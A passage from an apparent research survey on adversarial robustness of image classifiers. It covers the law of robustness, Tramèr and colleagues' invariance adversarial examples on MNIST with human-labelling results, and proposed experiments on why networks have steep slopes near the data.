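The law of robustness, a theoretical result, offers another reason for steepness. As More and colleagues explain, Bubeck and Sellke proved that, for certain data distributions, fitting n noisy labels in d dimensions with a small Lipschitz constant requires far more than n × d parameters. For CIFAR-10, n × d is 154 million, which is more parameters than many networks have. A later version by Wu and colleagues covers any bounded distribution, but its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows only as n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10. The law also concerns networks that fit label noise, and CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels,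 so the law is unlikely to explain much of the steepness near ordinary photographs.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes that adversarial examples arise because the set of inputs a network assigns to a class has too many dimensions. Removing adversarial examples might require reducing that number. Steep slopes would be a symptom here too, since a network whose classes all come close to every image has to change its answer over short distances. The paper also reviews the older idea that adversarial examples arise because they lie outside the set of natural images. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples within that set.

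### When a network is not sensitive enough

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that low sensitivity near an image can also be a fault. Their "invariance adversarial examples" are images changed so that people see a different class but the network's answer stays the same.

The problem arises because no simple norm matches human judgement. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is hardly visible. A network must respond to some changes of this size to recognise the pineapple, but it may then also respond to meaningless noise. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task.

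They tested this on MNIST by altering test images within an ℓ∞ budget and asking 40 people to label the results. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label:

| Budget | Automatic alterations that succeeded | Alterations by hand that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with the human labels only 12% of the time. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the original label for images that no longer showed the original digit.

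Robust networks generally did worse than ordinary ones on these images. On the 21 automatic alterations that succeeded at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time and an adversarially trained one never did. The sample is small, but the pattern was similar at 0.4. Even training with budgets below 0.1 made networks worse at noticing real changes.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to "overly robust" features, which predict the label in a tidy dataset but not in general. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST, and small perturbations barely affect it. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robust networks agree with people more often, though still less often than the undefended network.

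These findings also weaken the premise of the separation theorem. People saw a new digit in some images only 0.3 away from the original, so the safe radius for all the digits that people can recognise is at most 0.15. MNIST alone seems to allow a radius of up to 0.37, because its digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart. The lower limit of 0.15 is still above the budget of 0.1 that Yang and colleagues used.

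The objection is weaker for photographs at the usual perturbation sizes. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10, and that changes of 32/255 can turn one class into another. Both are more than three times the usual limit of 8/255.

### Experiments that would decide

The constructions above settle the claims about layer norms and the global constant, but not where steep slopes near the data come from. To test this, one could train networks on CIFAR-10 images with all but the first 512 principal components removed, then attack the networks only in the removed directions. The training images contain no features in those directions for the networks to learn. Every update to a fully connected first layer is a combination of training images, so without weight decay its weights in the removed directions keep their initial values. If the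 attacks succeed about as well as they do on networks trained on full images, initialisation is enough to explain the slopes. If they mostly fail, faint features in the full images are the better explanation. Repeating the test with smaller initial weights in the removed directions would show whether the remaining sensitivity comes from initialisation.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap in robust accuracy to training methods, while Prach and Lampert stress the amount of data. An experiment could vary the two separately, using new photographs rather than synthetic images, and measure robust accuracy on the same test set. If better methods close most of the gap with the amount of data fixed, the separation theorem is a useful guide to what is possible. If every method improves at a similar rate as data increases, the difficulty is learning a robust rule from few examples.

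The edge experiment also needs a control. One could train a network with the same alignment penalty and a second penalty that keeps the size of its gradients at the training images unchanged. If robustness still improved, the choice of features would matter beyond its effect on gradient size at those images.

To test the invariance objection, people would have to label photographs altered at several perturbation budgets, including 8/255. Researchers could then count how often the predictions of networks with different robust accuracies stay the same when the human label changes, and how often they change when the human label doesn't.
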